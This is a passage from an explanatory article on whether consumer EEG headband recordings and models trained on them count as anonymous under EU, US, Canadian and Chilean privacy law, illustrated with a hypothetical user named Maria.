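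To separate the two situations, the EDPB proposes comparing the anonymized dataset with a version anonymized in the same way but without Maria's recordings. If someone can infer her insomnia equally well from both, the conclusion comes from what is true of people in general. If the inference works only with the dataset that includes her recordings, it depends on them. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison.

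A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. This is hard to achieve with EEG because some sleepers in the 2025 anonymization experiment stayed far more recognizable than others after the researchers altered their signals. But an attack succeeds only if it gives the attacker good reason to trust a particular match. In one of the guidelines' examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the results is correct, so the EDPB doesn't count the attack as successful. A search that finds Maria along with a thousand strangers would fail for the same reason.

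### When is an AI model anonymous?

A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous in law. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) says that regulators should judge each model individually. To count as anonymous, a model must pose an insignificant risk both of someone extracting personal data about the people whose data trained it and of someone obtaining such data, intentionally or not, by querying the model.

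No one has published a successful extraction of data from a brain foundation model, which favors the companies, but hardly anyone has tried. A company that wants to rely on the opinion would need to run its own attacks on its model and keep the results. Publishing the model's parameters would weaken its case.

Even if a model is anonymous, the company needed a legal basis for training it on personal data. If the model produces embeddings from Maria's new recordings and the company stores them in her account, these embeddings are personal data, just as the recordings are.

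### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Millendorf in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Information would not be personal for an organization that can't itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a possible later recipient could. The provision on later recipients would have reversed part of what the Court of Justice had said two months earlier about passing data on.

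The EU's member states rejected the change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21, 2026. Their position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the Commission's wording. When White wrote, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, and final negotiations can't start until it does, so the existing definition applies for now.

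The Commission's version would mainly have helped recipients such as the university. It would have made little difference to the headband maker's own copy, because the company can identify Maria itself. Another part of the Council's position may matter more to headband makers: according to White, it would allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards. That would make it easier to train on EEG lawfully without claiming the data is anonymous.

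### Why American health privacy law rarely applies

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), regulates particular organizations rather than a type of data. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that sells headbands directly to the public is none of these. HIPAA protects Maria's EEG if her hospital records it, but usually not if she records it herself at home. EMOTIV's privacy policy uses the phrase "protected health information", but that doesn't make the company subject to HIPAA.

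HIPAA would apply if a hospital gave its patients headbands and hired the maker to process their recordings. The maker could then de-identify the recordings in one of two ways.

The first route, called Safe Harbor, requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier. Maria's name and email address are two of them. The company would also have to delete her account number, the headband's serial number, her IP address, and every part of the date except the year. In addition, it must not actually know that someone could use what remains to identify her.

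The list also includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and any other unique identifying characteristic. Lawyers can disagree about whether this covers raw EEG. The wording seems broad enough to include it, since programs that recognize people by their EEG are adapted from programs that recognize voices. But hospitals and universities have long shared EEG as de-identified data after removing names and dates.

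The second route is Expert Determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". For EEG, a careful expert would want to know what reference recordings the recipient has and how well a newly trained program recognizes people across recordings from different nights.

Unlike European law, HIPAA lets a hospital keep a key that links coded records to patients and still treat the coded copy as de-identified. The code must not be derived from information about the patient, and the hospital must not disclose the key. A random number would qualify, but a code calculated from the patient's email address would not. This partly explains why an American company may sincerely call its data de-identified when a European regulator would call the same data personal.

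### The Federal Trade Commission's test

Most headband makers answer instead to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2012 report on consumer privacy, the FTC described when it would regard data as no longer reasonably linkable to a person or device. The company must do three things:

- take reasonable measures to de-identify the data, so that it is justifiably confident that nobody could reasonably link the data to a particular person or device;
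- publicly commit not to re-identify the data;
- require by contract that anyone who receives the data doesn't re-identify it either.

The second and third conditions rely on promises, which the EDPB treats as only a supplement to technical protection. Neurable's promise not to re-identify anyone would satisfy the second condition, but it would do little to make data anonymous in Europe.

The 2012 report also says that companies holding both identifiable and de-identified data should keep the two apart. A headband maker could therefore argue that its training folder is de-identified because the engineers who use it have no access to customer accounts. The argument would be weak if the folder contained serial numbers, or if the same engineers could open the accounts. It would be harder to dismiss if the separation were strict, but no court appears to have ruled on it for EEG.

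The report is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by failing the test. But a company takes a legal risk if it tells customers something untrue. The FTC could challenge EMOTIV's statement that a recording on its own "cannot identify you" as deceptive if the evidence contradicted it.

The FTC has objected to weak forms of anonymity. In 2023 it alleged that the online therapy company BetterHelp had sent Facebook customers' email addresses in hashed form (scrambled by a formula), and that Facebook could match them to its own users. The FTC can also require a company to delete models built with users' data, as well as the data. In a 2021 settlement, it required this of Everalbum, a photo storage company that had developed face recognition models with its users' photos. A headband maker that misled customers about training models on their EEG recordings could in principle face a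 similar order.

### State laws on neural data

Several states have added brain data to their privacy laws. The table compares three of them.

| State | In force since | Neural data covered | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, when used or intended for identification | company needs consent |
| California | January 2025 | the same measurements, unless inferred from non-neural information | customer can limit some uses |
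| Connecticut | July 2026 | measurements of the central nervous system | company needs consent |

Montana took another approach and added neurotechnology data to its genetic privacy law in October 2025.

None of the three laws in the table applies to de-identified data, which they define much as the FTC's test does. Data qualifies only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about an identifiable person or otherwise link it to one, and the company makes the same promises the FTC's test requires. Adding "neural data" to these laws therefore strengthened protection for recordings that count as personal, but it did not settle when a recording stops being personal.

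Some details of the laws count against the headband maker. Under Colorado's definition, it also matters whether someone could link the data to a device that belongs to an identifiable person, so a serial number in the file is a problem. California lists a "unique pseudonym" among the identifiers that can make information personal, and code 58213 looks very much like one. A folder with no codes, serial numbers or exact times would be harder to decide. The company could still match the voltages to her account, but if it has blocked its own staff from doing so, lawyers could argue over whether that is a reasonable way to link them.

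Other details help the company. Colorado's phrase about identification seems to leave out EEG that a company uses only to track sleep. Those recordings would still be personal data, and might be sensitive if they reveal a health condition, but they would not be sensitive merely because they came from the brain. Colorado also lets a company refuse requests to see or delete pseudonymized data if it keeps the identifying information separate and can show that effective controls prevent it from using that information. Maria could therefore have no right to delete her recordings, even though they are still personal data.

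California's law applies mainly to businesses with yearly revenue above about $26 million and to those that trade in the data of at least 100,000 residents or households. A small headband maker may fall below both limits.

No federal law deals specifically with neural data. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the FTC to study how companies use neural data, identify gaps in the law and recommend rules, but it would not itself set a standard for de-identification. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

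### Canada

Interaxon is based in Toronto, so the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs much of what it does with customers' data. PIPEDA covers "information about an identifiable individual" but doesn't define de-identified or anonymized data. Under the usual test, from the 2008 Federal Court decision *Gordon v. Canada*, information is personal if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify a person from it, alone or combined with other available information.

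Maria's recording very probably meets this test when the headband maker holds it, because the company has the other information it needs to identify her. Under PIPEDA, a company must generally get meaningful consent to use personal information, and must normally ask again before using it for a new purpose. Removing names and email addresses before training is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't replace consent.

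For a recipient without accounts, the Canadian answer again depends on the circumstances. In 2023 the federal Privacy Commissioner examined the Public Health Agency of Canada's use of mobile phone location data during the pandemic. The Commissioner concluded that de-identification and the limits on the agency's access had reduced the risk of re-identification below a serious possibility. The decision applied a different law to a different kind of data, but its reasoning resembles the European court's reasoning about Deloitte.

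Quebec has more precise rules, which apply to companies that collect information from people there. Information that no longer directly identifies a person is de-identified, but it is still personal information. Information is anonymized only if it is reasonably foreseeable, at all times, that it "irreversibly" no longer identifies the person, directly or indirectly. Regulations from 2024 require companies to assess whether someone could isolate a person's data, connect datasets about the same person or infer personal information. These criteria are similar to the EDPB's.

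Under these definitions, the headband maker's copy is de-identified at best. Quebec lets companies use de-identified information without consent when they need it for study, research or statistics. It is debatable whether training a commercial sleep model counts as research, but a company that relied on this exception would be admitting that the recordings are personal information.

### The Chilean ruling against EMOTIV

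Chile's Supreme Court is the only court known to have considered the anonymization defense in a case about a consumer EEG headset. Guido Girardi had promoted a 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. He then bought an EMOTIV Insight and used it with a free license, which let EMOTIV store his recordings in its cloud. He couldn't export them without paying to upgrade the license.

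Girardi asked the courts to protect his constitutional rights. EMOTIV answered that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized customers' data before using it for research. A lower court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor.

The judges held that a company that collects data for one purpose can't use it for another unless the person knows and agrees, and that Chilean law requires express consent for scientific research. Accepting the headset's general terms did not count as express consent, and anonymizing the data afterward did not make up for the lack of it. The judges did not examine whether anyone could recognize Girardi from his brainwaves. They ordered EMOTIV to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to review the device.

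The ruling shows that a company can lose even if a court never questions its claim of anonymity, because the company first needed permission to collect the recordings and turn them into research data. It does not prove that EEG is always identifiable. It binds only the parties and rests on a constitutional provision that few other countries have.

Chile has since passed a general data protection law, due to take effect on December 1, 2026. It defines anonymization as an irreversible procedure that destroys the link between the data and the person. A company that keeps Maria's account and the original recording has not destroyed that link, even if it removes her name from a copy. EMOTIV comes closer to the definition by destroying the link after a customer deletes an account. But the definition also requires that the data no longer allow anyone to identify the person, so lawyers could still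 dispute whether a recording is anonymous if someone might match it to a new account.
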